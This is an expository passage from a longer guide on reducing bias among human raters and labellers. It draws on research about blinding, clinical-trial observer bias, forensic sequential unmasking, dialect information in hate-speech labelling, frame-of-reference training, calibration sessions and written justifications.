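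These people were writing items, not labelling them, so the result may not fully apply to labelling. But if every example of an offensive comment in the newspaper's guidelines contains a swear word, raters may learn to look for swearing, even though it counts only when aimed at someone. The examples should therefore include polite attacks and harmless swearing. Parmar and colleagues also suggest showing each worker a different random selection from a large pool of examples, so that no single pattern influences everyone.

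Narrow rules can leave out part of what the task is meant to measure. "I'm sure the new councillor did her very best, bless her" contains no insult, threat or demand for exclusion, so the newspaper's rules would allow it, although many readers would find it demeaning. Quinn's rubric has the same limitation, since a story can recount an event in detail and still be badly written. The newspaper can find such gaps by having a few people answer the original, vague question for a sample of comments, then reading the comments where their answers differ from the labels the rules produce. Some of those differences will come from the bias that the rules were meant to remove, and others from offensive comments that the rules don't cover.

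Expectations about a person can also affect scores when graders use a rubric. In *Cognitive Bias in the Rubric Evaluation of Student Performance*, Reibel (2022) had 219 white educators grade the same student essay with a rubric. Reibel randomly varied whether the student was called Jake or Jamal, and whether graders also saw a favourable profile of the student's earlier work, an unfavourable one or none. The rubric had an overall four-point scale and separate binary judgements on the thesis, the evidence and the sophistication of the writing.

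The profile affected scores, but the name made no detectable difference. The essay averaged 2.93 points with the favourable profile, 2.43 with the unfavourable one and 2.52 with only a name. The favourable profile multiplied the odds of a higher overall score by about 3.7 compared with the unfavourable one. On the separate judgements, it multiplied the odds of success by about 3.5 for sophistication, 2.0 for evidence and 1.8 for thesis. Sophistication is arguably the vaguest of the three, so this ordering fits the idea that vague criteria let more bias through, but the differences could be due to chance.

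Reibel didn't include a group that graded without a rubric, so the rubric may have reduced the profile's effect or done nothing. The result for names is too imprecise to add much to Quinn's evidence on race, since it is consistent with anything from odds a third lower for Jake to odds 75% higher. The study does show that a substantial bias can remain with a rubric when graders know how well a student did before. Withholding the profile would have been easy in this experiment, unlike in most classrooms.

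## Deciding what raters see

The graders in Reibel's experiment favoured the student with the good record because they had seen it. Blinding means withholding such a cue from raters. They may be as biased as before, but they can't tell which items to favour, so they don't have to notice their bias, want to correct it or guess its size.

### Blinding a labelling project

A newspaper that wants raters to identify abusive comments could blind them in four steps:

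1. List everything the rater can see. Besides the comment itself, the screen might show a username, a profile picture, the number of likes, the article and an earlier moderator's decision.
2. Decide which of these could change the correct label under the coding rules. The article could, because it may show whom the comment is about. The profile picture couldn't.
3. Remove the irrelevant cues, and mask any that also appear in the text, for example by replacing a username with "[commenter]". Somebody who won't be labelling the comments should do this.
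4. Show a sample of the masked comments to people outside the labelling team and ask them to guess what is missing.

The earlier moderator's decision is a cue that is easy to overlook. *Biased and Biasing*, an article on bias in the legal system, describes a 2024 Oregon court ruling on a firearms examination. The court barred testimony that a second examiner had verified the result, because the second examiner already knew the first one's conclusion. A second label is likewise a poor check if the rater has already seen the first.

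The guessing test gives an idea of how much bias could remain. Suppose men and women each wrote half the comments, and people guess the author's sex correctly 70% of the time. If raters relied on such guesses as much as on a displayed name, a bias of 0.3 points would shrink to 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.12 points. A test needs about 195 independent guesses to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 60% accuracy from chance. Labellers shouldn't guess until they have finished labelling, because the question would draw their attention to the cue.

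Medical researchers sometimes make the same check by asking assessors to guess which group each participant was in. *Telehealth in Informal Caregivers of Stroke Survivors* describes a pilot trial in which these guesses were related to the true allocation, perhaps because participants had accidentally given assessors clues. Many trial reports give less detail about blinding. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found 18 trials that relied on ratings by assessors or clinicians. All 18 reported blinding, but five didn't explain how they had maintained it.

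### What happened in clinical trials

The most evidence on blinding comes from medicine, where an assessor who knows which patients received a new treatment may judge their recovery more generously. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials with 4,391 patients. In each trial, some assessors knew who had received the treatment and others did not, and both groups judged the same or nearly the same patients. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

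For each trial, the researchers calculated two odds ratios, one from the unblinded assessors' ratings and one from the blinded assessors'. An odds ratio below 1 means that patients given the new treatment had lower odds of a bad outcome than the control group. The researchers divided the unblinded ratio by the blinded one. The result averaged 0.64 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), so the treatments looked considerably better to assessors who knew which patients had received them.

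A few changed labels can produce such a difference. Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and blinded assessors count 20 failures with the treatment and 25 without it. The odds ratio is (20 ÷ 80) ÷ (25 ÷ 75) = 0.75. If unblinded assessors count six of the 20 treated failures as successes, it falls to (14 ÷ 86) ÷ (25 ÷ 75) = 0.49, which is 0.65 times the blinded figure. The two sets of assessors still agree on 97% of the patients. In the real trials, they agreed on a median of 78%, and reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the difference.

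Unblinded assessors were also more lenient in general. They counted 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treatment groups. Only the extra leniency towards treated patients counts as bias.

Blinded and unblinded assessors often differed in more than what they knew, which weakens the comparison. In one cosmetic trial, for example, the unblinded clinician inspected patients' faces in person, while the blinded evaluators used photographs. All the trials had at least one possible problem of this kind, although Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no clear sign that these problems explained the result. The ratio also ranged from 0.02 to 14.4 across trials, so the researchers advise against using the average to correct the results of an unblinded trial.

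Reviews of other kinds of outcome found similar results. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that unblinded assessors exaggerated treatment effects by 0.23 standard deviations on subjective rating scales, and also exaggerated effects on how long patients took to reach a given outcome.

But studies that compare trials with blinded assessors to trials without them have often found no effect of blinding. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison in 46 groups of trials with subjective outcomes. The average ratio was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18), and more subjective outcomes didn't clearly show more bias. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* also found no effect of blinding assessors, with a ratio of 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07) across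 858 trials. However, it examined side effects, and assessors may have weaker hopes about those than about whether a treatment works.

Comparisons within trials are more informative for a labelling project because they come closer to a matched-cue test. Trials that blind their assessors may differ from other trials in their patients, their size and how carefully everything else is done. Moustgaard and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could have hidden an effect, and they recommend that trials continue to use blinding. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined three reviews of within-trial comparisons, covering 83 trials, and estimated 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92). The average bias is therefore probably real but smaller than the 2012 figure suggests. The average also includes assessors with no preference for either treatment, and blinding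 can't improve their ratings.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the context

Forensic examiners face a harder problem because they need some of the information that biases them. To decide whether a fingerprint from a crime scene belongs to a suspect, an examiner has to look at the suspect's prints. But after studying those prints, the examiner may start to find their features in a smudged mark. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, and an official inquiry found that this kind of circular reasoning had contributed to the error.

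Examiners also often receive information they don't need. According to *Biased and Biasing*, more than 40% of formal requests for forensic examination mention whether the suspect has a criminal record. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* tested the effect of such information by assigning it at random. Participants compared a perpetrator's face with three candidates. They judged a candidate to look more like the perpetrator, and picked him more often, if they had read that he had committed similar crimes. A randomly assigned high similarity score, presented as the software's, also made a candidate look more similar. Labelling tools that display a model's suggested label give raters a similar cue.

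*Sequential Unmasking*, a letter from 2008, proposed that DNA examiners interpret the crime-scene evidence before they learn anything that might bias them. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015) developed this into linear sequential unmasking in *Context Management Toolbox*. The examiner first analyses the mark from the crime scene and records the findings, along with a level of confidence. The examiner sees the suspect's sample only after this, and may then change the recorded findings only within set limits.

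A later version extends the procedure to judgements that don't involve comparing two samples. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should see only relevant information, starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For example, a pathologist would examine the body before reading anyone's account of the death. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) describes a tool to help laboratories do this, because they have had little concrete guidance.

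*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found 29 studies of confirmation bias in 14 forensic disciplines. This is broad evidence that context biases examiners, but it doesn't show that sequential unmasking solves the problem.

Raters could label the text alone, then see the context and label it again. Comparing the two labels shows how often the context changes raters' minds, and in which direction. But this takes longer, and raters may stick to their first answer to appear consistent.

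### Telling raters about dialect

Raters sometimes go wrong because they know too little. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which in African American English can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, an automated toxicity detector, gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. The researchers also trained a classifier on a widely used collection of labelled tweets. Among tweets that the original raters had not considered offensive, it wrongly flagged 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in English associated with white Americans.

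Hiding the dialect would have meant rewriting the tweets, so the researchers gave workers more information instead. They collected five labels for each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, using different workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk for each condition. The 110 workers in the control condition saw only the tweet. Another 143 were also told when an AI system had estimated that the tweet was in African American English. The remaining 81 were told that the author was likely Black. Workers could say if the system's guess seemed wrong. In all conditions, they judged whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

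The table shows the answers for tweets in African American English.

| What workers learned | "Yes", offensive to anyone | "Maybe" | "No" | "Yes", offensive to me |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% | 26.9% |
| The dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% | 23.2% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information lowered the share of tweets that workers considered offensive to anyone, by 9 and 12 percentage points. When Sap and colleagues counted "maybe" as half a "yes", the average fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both cases. Only the information about race had a significant effect on whether workers found the tweets offensive to themselves.

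The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels (p < 0.001) suggest. The tests compare thousands of labels, but each worker in the race condition supplied an average of 83, so a few unusually tolerant workers could have moved the result. The paper also doesn't mention randomly assigning workers to the three separate groups, though the proportion of white workers was similar in each, between 72% and 77%.

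### Did this remove a bias or add one?

Telling raters a tweet's dialect is arguably a correction, because the dialect changes what the words mean. Even a fair-minded rater will misread the tweet if they don't know that "-ass" can be a harmless suffix. Knowing the dialect helps them interpret the words, just as knowing that a text is in Dutch would.

But workers might also have become more lenient towards anything they believed a Black person had written. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that workers' wish not to seem prejudiced may have affected their answers. The experiment had no independent set of correct labels, so the fall from 42 to 33 tweets per hundred labelled offensive could mean fewer false alarms, more missed insults, or both.

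Two additions to the experiment could separate these explanations. The first is a set of tweets that speakers of the dialect have already sorted into harmless remarks and real attacks. If the information corrects misreadings, workers should flag fewer of the harmless tweets and about as many of the attacks as before. The second is to attach the note about race at random to tweets in standard English. A change in those labels would show that workers were responding to the author's race rather than understanding the language better.

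Unlike a reminder, the method gives raters information about the item instead of about themselves. A warning that names a bias leaves raters to work out how much to correct, whereas a note about dialect can change how they read the sentence, and it doesn't accuse anyone of bias. But the instructions also explained that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, which comes close to a coding rule and indicates which way the labels should move. The experiment can't separate the effect of this explanation from the effect of the notes on individual tweets.

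For a project using this approach, it is better to tell raters the dialect than the author's race. Dialect bears directly on what the words mean, and giving it produced the same average reduction on the question about offence to anyone as giving race did. The race labels were also guessed from dialect, although many Black Americans don't write in African American English and some people who do aren't Black.

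### The same cue can mislead or inform

Whether to hide or supply a cue depends on the question raters have to answer, as these examples show:

| Cue | Hide it if raters are judging | Show it if raters are judging |
|---|---|---|
| Party name | What policy a manifesto sentence states | What a typical voter would take the sentence to mean |
| Author's dialect | How well a post supports its argument | Whether a word in it is an insult |
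| Student's earlier marks | The quality of one essay | How much the student has improved |

An informative cue can be worth hiding from raters if someone else will take it into account later. *Biased and Biasing* gives the example of a DNA analyst who knows that an eyewitness has identified the suspect. Suppose the court starts from even odds, the eyewitness's evidence raises the odds of guilt to 4 to 1, and the DNA alone would multiply the odds by five. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the correct odds are 20 to 1. But if the analyst factors in the eyewitness's evidence and reports that the DNA multiplies the odds by 20, the court will multiply by four again and arrive at 80 to 1. Similarly, if coders use a party's reputation to label its manifesto, a political scientist who combines the labels with other evidence of that reputation will count the reputation twice.

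If raters need a cue for only part of the task, the project can divide the work. A pathologist can't perform an autopsy without seeing the race of the deceased, but *Biased and Biasing* suggests that a second pathologist who doesn't know it could judge from the X-rays whether the injuries are consistent with a fall. In a labelling project, one person could use the full conversation to identify whom a comment is about, and another could then judge the comment with only that information added.

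### Where blinding fails

Masking often leaves clues. Removing party names, as in the Austrian manifesto experiment, doesn't stop coders from recognising a well-known slogan or a policy that only one party supports. Some medical images also reveal the treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which X-rays showed ceramic material that only the treated patients had received, so their results apply to assessors who were reasonably well blinded.

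More careful masking sometimes helps. Researchers in one study digitally altered X-rays of hip fractures to hide the type of implant, and surgeons' quality ratings remained just as reliable. For recorded interviews, a transcript hides the speaker's face and accent, but it also removes the tone of voice, which raters may need in order to recognise sarcasm. A project should compare a few dozen masked items with the originals to check whether masking has changed the correct label.

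Blinding is impossible when the cue is part of what raters are judging. Nobody can assess pronunciation without hearing an accent or label a facial expression without seeing a face. The remaining options are to give raters information that helps them interpret the cue, to split the judgement into narrower questions, or to accept some bias and measure it with a matched-cue test.

### A rule for deciding

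Raters should see a cue only if changing it, and nothing else about the item, would change the label that the coding rules require. They should see it in the least revealing form that still lets them apply the rules. If they need the cue for only some items, or if it is both useful and likely to prejudice them, they should record a label before seeing it.

Suppose a charity asks raters to score scholarship essays for the quality of their arguments. Changing the name of an applicant's school wouldn't make the argument better or worse, so the charity should remove the name from the form and mask it in the essay. If test readers can still pick out private-school applicants because their essays mention skiing holidays, the charity could choose a topic that gives applicants less reason to write about their own lives.

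The newspaper's raters might have to label the comment "One down, forty to go". It is a harmless joke about the council's progress if it appears under an article about potholes, but it wishes harm on the other forty councillors if it appears under a report of a councillor's death. Raters need to see the headline, and perhaps the comment that this one replies to, but they still don't need the username.

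## Training raters on shared examples

Some irrelevant cues can't be hidden, and even a good written rule leaves raters to decide how much detail counts as "some detail". Many projects therefore train their raters before they start labelling. Most research on this training comes from psychologists who study how managers assess employees, and they have mainly compared two methods.

Rater error training is essentially a long reminder, with exercises, to recognise and avoid common scoring faults such as the halo effect, leniency (scoring everybody too high) and central tendency (avoiding both ends of the scale). Frame-of-reference training teaches a standard instead, and the trainer doesn't have to mention bias. Raters learn what each score means, practise on examples that experts have already scored, and find out where and why their scores differ from the experts' scores.

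### Error training against a shared standard

Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 American students to four groups of 27. One group had error training, one had frame-of-reference training (which Pulakos called accuracy training), one had a mixture of both, and one had none. Each course lasted about 90 minutes. The students then watched six scripted recordings in which actors played managers talking to a difficult employee, and rated each manager on five seven-point scales, such as how well he resolved conflict. Fourteen experts, half of them graduate students in psychology, had already rated the performances, and their average rating served as the correct score.

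Both courses used the same two practice recordings. In the error training, the trainer deliberately misled students by introducing the first manager as a very good interviewer, although the experts' scores for him ranged from 3.3 on one scale to 6.1 on another. Students who rated him high on every scale learned that they had committed the halo error, and the group discussed how to avoid it, for example by looking for both strengths and weaknesses. In the frame-of-reference training, the trainer first went through examples of high, average and low performance on each scale. Students then rated the same manager and discussed which of his actions justified which score. The trainer used the experts' scores to steer the discussion but didn't announce them.

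| Training | Average distance from experts' scores | Correlation with experts' scores | Average leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 0.68 | +0.27 |
| Error training | 1.22 | 0.77 | +0.38 |
| Frame-of-reference training | 0.92 | 0.84 | −0.01 |
| Both | 1.06 | 0.77 | −0.03 |

(The correlations are converted from the transformed values in the thesis.)

Students with error training spread their scores for each manager more widely, which researchers usually take as a sign of less halo. But their scores were just as lenient as those of untrained students and not significantly closer to the experts' scores. Frame-of-reference training cut the average distance from the experts' scores by about 30% and eliminated the leniency. Error training did beat no training on the correlation measure.

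Adding error training to frame-of-reference training made the correlation significantly worse. The average distance also rose, but that difference could be due to chance. The trainer had to fit twice as much material into the same 90 minutes, so the students may have absorbed less of it. However, several said they had deliberately spread out their scores to "avoid the errors" when they would have preferred to rate a manager more uniformly.

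A more recent trial had the opposite result. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, tested several courses on 85 Spanish students and 42 employees. People who took a combined course covering rating errors, observation skills and a shared standard gave ratings of an office worker's tasks that were closest to the experts'. The student groups had only 15 to 19 members each, so it is unclear whether error training adds anything to a good frame-of-reference course.

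In Pulakos's experiment, frame-of-reference training improved accuracy on only three of the five scales. Pulakos suggests that those three had clearer descriptions. For example, a top score for developing the employee required actions such as setting dates to discuss his progress, while a top score for rapport required the manager to discuss problems in a "warm and supportive manner". If this explanation is right, training can't make up for vague coding rules.

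### How halo can fall without better scores

The manager in the second practice recording was bad at everything. The experts gave him 2.8, 1.5, 2.1, 2.7 and 2.3 on the five scales. A rater who gave him 2 on every scale would appear to show a strong halo effect, but would differ from the experts by only about 0.5 points on average. A rater who had learned to distrust uniform scores might give him 4, 1, 3, 2 and 1, which looks more discriminating but differs from the experts' scores by about 0.9 points on average.

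The usual measures of rating errors don't compare ratings with a correct answer. In *Rating the Ratings*, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) reviewed more than 20 articles and found that researchers inferred halo from a small spread or high correlations among a rater's scores, and leniency mostly from an average above the midpoint of the scale. The leniency measure assumes that the average employee belongs at the midpoint, but as Saal and colleagues point out, employers try to make that false by hiring and training good people. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989) combined ten studies with 1,096 participants and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between such error measures and accuracy.

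Raters can get the overall amount of spread right and still rate inaccurately. In Pulakos's experiment, the scores of students with error training were about as strongly correlated across the five scales as the experts' scores were, so the students as a group hadn't overcorrected. They must often have put the high and low marks in the wrong places.

Earlier trials found similar problems. Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, found that training reduced halo but did not improve accuracy. Bernardin and Pence (1980) found that students given error training rated less accurately than untrained students, as *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) recounts. Bernardin and Pence concluded that the training had taught students a new habit of giving lower and more varied scores, whatever the person they were rating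 had done. Wegener and Petty's later model of correction by guesswork would predict this result.

### How much a shared standard helps, and why

In a meta-analysis, Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) found that frame-of-reference training improved raters' accuracy by an average of 0.83 standard deviations compared with no training or a control course. A later meta-analysis, *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), included over four times as many studies and found an average improvement of 0.50. If accuracy is normally distributed, the average trained rater is more accurate than 80% of untrained raters by the first estimate and 69% by the second. The later estimate is safer to plan with because it draws on more studies.

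How much this training helps depends on the definition of accuracy. Roch and colleagues found some of the largest gains on a measure introduced by Borman, which correlates a rater's scores with the experts' on each scale. Stamoulis objects that this measure ignores how far apart the scores are. A rater who scores every essay exactly two points too low gets a perfect correlation. That error would be harmless if a charity used the essays only to find its ten best applicants, but not if it rejected everyone below a fixed score.

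It is also unclear which part of the training makes it effective. Bernardin and Pence also tested an early version of frame-of-reference training that included a lecture and discussion but no practice ratings or feedback, and it did no better than no training. Some later trials gave practice and feedback to the frame-of-reference group but not to the error-training group. Stamoulis notes that in one of these trials, the frame-of-reference training lasted 30 minutes and the error training 15. Such trials can't show whether the shared standard or the extra practice caused the difference in results.

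In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) tested practice, feedback and teaching content separately, using a more demanding control group than earlier studies. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. The teaching content made raters agree more with each other but did not make them more accurate than the control group. An earlier thesis, *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs*, also found that feedback on accuracy improved some kinds of accuracy without any lecture.

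Pulakos's results are consistent with this, even though the error-training group practised on the same recordings as the other group and did worse. The trainer told the error-training group whether their scores followed a suspicious pattern, but told the other group what the manager had done well or badly. A project with a limited budget should therefore spend more of it on scored examples than on slides, and the feedback should be about the items.

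Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond rating accuracy*, pooled four earlier studies to see what the training changes. In these studies, 471 students at three American universities watched videos of two executives, one weak and one strong. Students who had taken a 45-minute frame-of-reference course gave the strong executive about the same marks as a control group who had taken a general course on assessing performance. The main difference was that they gave the weak executive lower marks on five of six scales. The gap between the two executives accounted for 55% of the variation in the frame-of-reference students' marks and 34% in the control group's. Individual raters' differing reactions to the two executives accounted for 13% and 23% respectively.

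Gorman and colleagues suggest adding more examples of poor performance to the training. But only one executive was weak, so something else about him or his video could explain the result. The control group also hadn't practised on a video, so this analysis can't separate the effect of practice from that of the standard.

### Running a calibration session

A calibration session is a practical form of frame-of-reference training. Suppose the charity wants its raters to score scholarship essays from 1 to 5 for the quality of their arguments, and has already written coding rules. It could proceed as follows:

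1. **Choose anchor items.** Three experienced readers independently score about 100 essays from earlier years, with names and schools masked. They then discuss their differences and record an agreed score for each essay, along with the passages that support it. The anchors should cover every score and include borderline cases, elegant essays with weak arguments and clumsy essays with strong ones. If the readers can't agree on an essay, they should drop it or improve the rules.
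2. **Score alone.** Each new rater scores a few anchors before any discussion. Otherwise raters may follow their most confident colleague, and the trainer won't know who started where. Newman, Brodsky and colleagues (2016), in *Frame-of-Reference Training*, likewise had 21 members of Harvard Medical School's faculty rate a recorded lecture before training them to assess teaching.
3. **Compare.** The trainer displays everyone's scores next to the agreed ones.
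4. **Discuss.** Starting with the widest gaps, raters point to the passages that led to their scores, and the trainer explains the agreed score.
5. **Score again.** Raters score new anchors, because they would remember the answers to the old ones.
6. **Apply a pass mark.** Raters who miss it get more practice or a different task.
7. **Check for drift.** The project mixes further anchors, unmarked, into the ordinary work.

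The discussion is useful because written coding rules aren't always enough. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of search dog handlers, found that a list of benchmarks for each score was insufficient for at least some of them. Raters also arrive with their own ideas of good work. According to *Workplace-based assessment*, a study in medical education, ignoring these ideas may be a major reason why rater training so often disappoints. For example, a rater who thinks a good essay is mainly a well-written one needs to hear why that standard is wrong for this task.

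Comparing neighbouring scores helps because most raters can tell a 1 from a 5 but may need several examples to tell a 3 from a 4. *Teaching raters to see* (2026) lists this comparison among the usual exercises in training assessors for the health professions. Too many scales at once can overwhelm raters. Pulakos planned to use seven, but cut two after trial groups couldn't absorb them all in 90 minutes.

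Here are some invented results for three raters. They score essays A to D before the discussion and essays E to H afterwards.

| | Before (A, B, C, D) | Average distance | After (E, F, G, H) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed scores | 2, 4, 3, 5 | | 3, 2, 5, 4 | |
| Rater 1 | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 1.00 | 3, 2, 4, 4 | 0.25 |
| Rater 2 | 3, 3, 3, 4 | 0.75 | 3, 3, 5, 4 | 0.25 |
| Rater 3 | 4, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 3, 4, 5, 3 | 0.75 |

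Rater 1 ranked the essays in the correct order but consistently scored them one point too low. Rater 2 bunched scores in the middle. Both raters improved. Rater 3 wrongly gave essay A a 4, then made the same mistake with essay F. If both essays are elegant but contain little argument, this rater is still rewarding style and needs more examples of such essays.

Four essays are enough to start a discussion but too few to decide who passes. Suppose raters must match the agreed scores exactly on 80% of essays to pass. On a test of 20 essays, a rater who matches 70% of the time in the long run has a 24% chance of passing by luck, and one who matches 90% of the time has a 96% chance of passing. With 50 essays, those chances are 8% and 99%. The charity could save time by giving everyone 20 essays and testing only the borderline raters on another 30.

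Frame-of-reference training should include all raters, even those who seem sound at the start. Bernardin and Buckley, who proposed it in 1981, thought it would mainly help raters with unusual standards. Stamoulis tested this and found no clear sign that those raters' accuracy improved more than other people's.

Drift checks matter because most experiments test raters straight after training, whereas a labelling project may last for months. Pulakos's students, for example, rated the managers immediately afterwards. If the noise in one score has a standard deviation of 0.7, a rater's average deviation from the agreed scores over ten anchors has a standard error of 0.22, so an average half a point below those scores is worth discussing with the rater. Anchors can also reveal a whole team becoming stricter together, which measures of agreement between raters would not detect.

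Calibration suits only projects that take the prescriptive approach.

### Accurate raters can still be biased

Nearly all of these studies measure accuracy or agreement rather than bias towards a group. Under the scoring model, training can make raters much more accurate just by reducing noise and differences in severity. Suppose raters' severity averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.8, noise has a standard deviation of 1, and an irrelevant cue adds 0.3 points to half the essays. The root-mean-square error is 1.30. If training reduces the two standard deviations to 0.4 and 0.7, the error falls by more than a third, to 0.83, even if essays with the cue still get an extra 0.3 points.

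A clear standard may also reduce the bias by leaving less room for expectations about the author, but there is little direct evidence for this. *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings* (Kraiger and Ford, 1985) combined 74 studies in which white raters assessed 17,159 people and 14 studies in which Black raters assessed 2,428. Both groups of raters tended to give higher scores to people of their own race, with average correlations of about 0.2. Kraiger and Ford examined whether this pattern depended on five features of the studies, including whether the raters had been trained. They report substantial differences for only two of these, the study's setting and the proportion of Black people in the group.

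This is weak evidence against training. Studies that trained raters may have differed from the rest in many other ways, and most of them took place before frame-of-reference training was common. The correlations also include any real differences in performance, so they don't measure bias alone.

Latham, Wexley and Pursell tested an error-training workshop in 1975. Pulakos reports that it sharply reduced several errors, including the tendency to favour people similar to oneself, and according to Stamoulis there were still benefits after six months. This supports error training, but a rater who stops favouring people with similar interests can still mark down a dialect.

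Training can also spread the trainers' bias. Stamoulis describes frame-of-reference training as teaching everyone the organisation's standard, and the organisation's experts supply the scores that count as correct. Suppose the charity's experienced readers overrate essays from private schools by 0.3 points, while new raters overrate them by 0.1. If the feedback works, the new raters' bias will rise to 0.3 points. The charity will record this as an improvement in accuracy, because it measures accuracy against the experienced readers' scores. Near-perfect agreement among the experts, such as the median coefficient of 0.97 in Pulakos's experiment, doesn't rule out a bias they share.

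The best defence is to mask the cue while the experts set the agreed scores. If they can't judge the item without it, the charity can prepare two versions that differ only in the cue, show each version to half the experts, and use one agreed score for both. The people who choose the anchors should also check that the weak examples don't all come from one kind of author, or raters may learn to associate that group with low scores.

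The same anchors can then measure bias during the project. Suppose 40 raters each score ten anchor essays, and for each rater the charity randomly chooses five of the ten to carry the cue. If noise has a standard deviation of 0.7 points and raters have similar biases, the standard error of the average cue effect is 0.07 points, so a shared bias of 0.2 points would be clearly visible. To find out whether calibration had reduced the bias, the charity would also need a randomly chosen group of raters who had read the coding rules but did not attend the session.

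## Asking raters for written reasons

In a calibration session, raters point to the passages that led to their scores, and a project can ask for something similar with every label. A structured justification is a record of evidence or reasons that the rater must supply, in a fixed form, with or before the label. The table lists three versions of it, along with the looser practice of asking for an explanation after the label. Each is meant to interrupt a biased judgement at a different step.

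| What the rater writes | When | How it is meant to help |
|---|---|---|
| A passage copied from the item | With the label | A rater who finds nothing to quote may notice that the label rests on something else |
| Specific observations, good and bad | After seeing the item, before scoring | It brings back details that contradict the rater's expectations |
| The criteria that will decide the label | Before seeing the item | The rater can't pick criteria to suit a favoured author |
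| An explanation of the verdict | After the label | Raters who expect to explain themselves may judge more carefully |

### Copying the evidence

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk whether web pages were relevant to a search, such as one for dogs to adopt. Each of 700 pages got five judgements from workers who only chose an answer, and five from workers who also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page to support it. Existing judgements from TREC, a long-running programme for testing search engines, were treated as the correct answers.

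Single workers were right 65% of the time without an excerpt and 80% with one. When the researchers combined five judgements per page, accuracy rose from 86% without excerpts to 92% with them. Agreement between workers also rose, from a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 to 0.79. The six-point gain is safer to rely on than the 15-point gain for single workers, because the 65% figure looks too low. Five workers who are each right 65% of the time, and whose errors are independent, would reach only about 76% by majority vote, well below the 86% reported.

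These gains came without anyone reading the excerpts. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that having to find a passage makes workers think, and that faking a plausible one takes as much effort as doing the task honestly. The extra step may also have put off careless workers, and so changed who did the job as well as how they did it. When the researchers used the excerpts to filter judgements, discarding those whose excerpts had little in common with other workers' excerpts, combined accuracy reached 96%.

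Asking for an excerpt added little time for experienced workers. Those who had completed at least 20 judgements took 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. They were only 8% of the workforce but did about half the work. Three judgements with excerpts were nearly 90% accurate, better than five without, and took these workers 87 seconds in total instead of 135. The added time may be greater in other projects. McDonnell and colleagues cite an earlier one in which marking the evidence typically doubled the time that two trusted raters needed. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, the later journal version by Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, also lists greater transparency as a benefit.

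The experiment did not vary an irrelevant cue, so it shows that accuracy and agreement improved, but not that bias fell. Quoting the text can easily leave a bias in place. Suppose a coder reads a "modern and objective" immigration policy as welcoming when the Greens propose it and as restrictive when the Freedom Party does. The coder can quote the same three words as evidence for either label.

### Recalling observations before scoring

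Managers often rate employees from memory, and people who expect good work tend to remember good work. Before any scoring, Baltes and Parker (2000) had raters list specific good and bad behaviours they had observed. Among 169 raters, this structured recall reduced the effect of prior expectations on the ratings.

Bauer and Baltes (2002) tested the same method on gender bias with 247 students, who read about the work of a male or female professor. Students with traditional views of women rated the female professor less favourably and less accurately, but these differences disappeared among students who did the recall exercise. Both experiments measured bias itself, so they are more relevant here than most research on written reasons.

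Labellers usually have the item in front of them, so they have less to remember. The nearest equivalent is to list evidence for and against a label before choosing it. This should still help raters who would otherwise stop looking once they found what they expected, but it won't help if the expectation changes how they see the evidence. Neither experiment tested a task of this kind.

### Committing to criteria first

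People can also discriminate by changing which qualifications they value. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of hiring and college admissions in which gender or race influenced people's choices. Participants justified those choices by inflating the value of whichever qualifications their preferred candidate had, which let them appear unbiased to themselves and to others.

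Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) found the same pattern when people chose a police chief. Participants decided that the job called for the strengths the man had, although they did not think he was tougher or better educated than a woman with the same description. In another experiment, participants who committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicants' gender did not discriminate.

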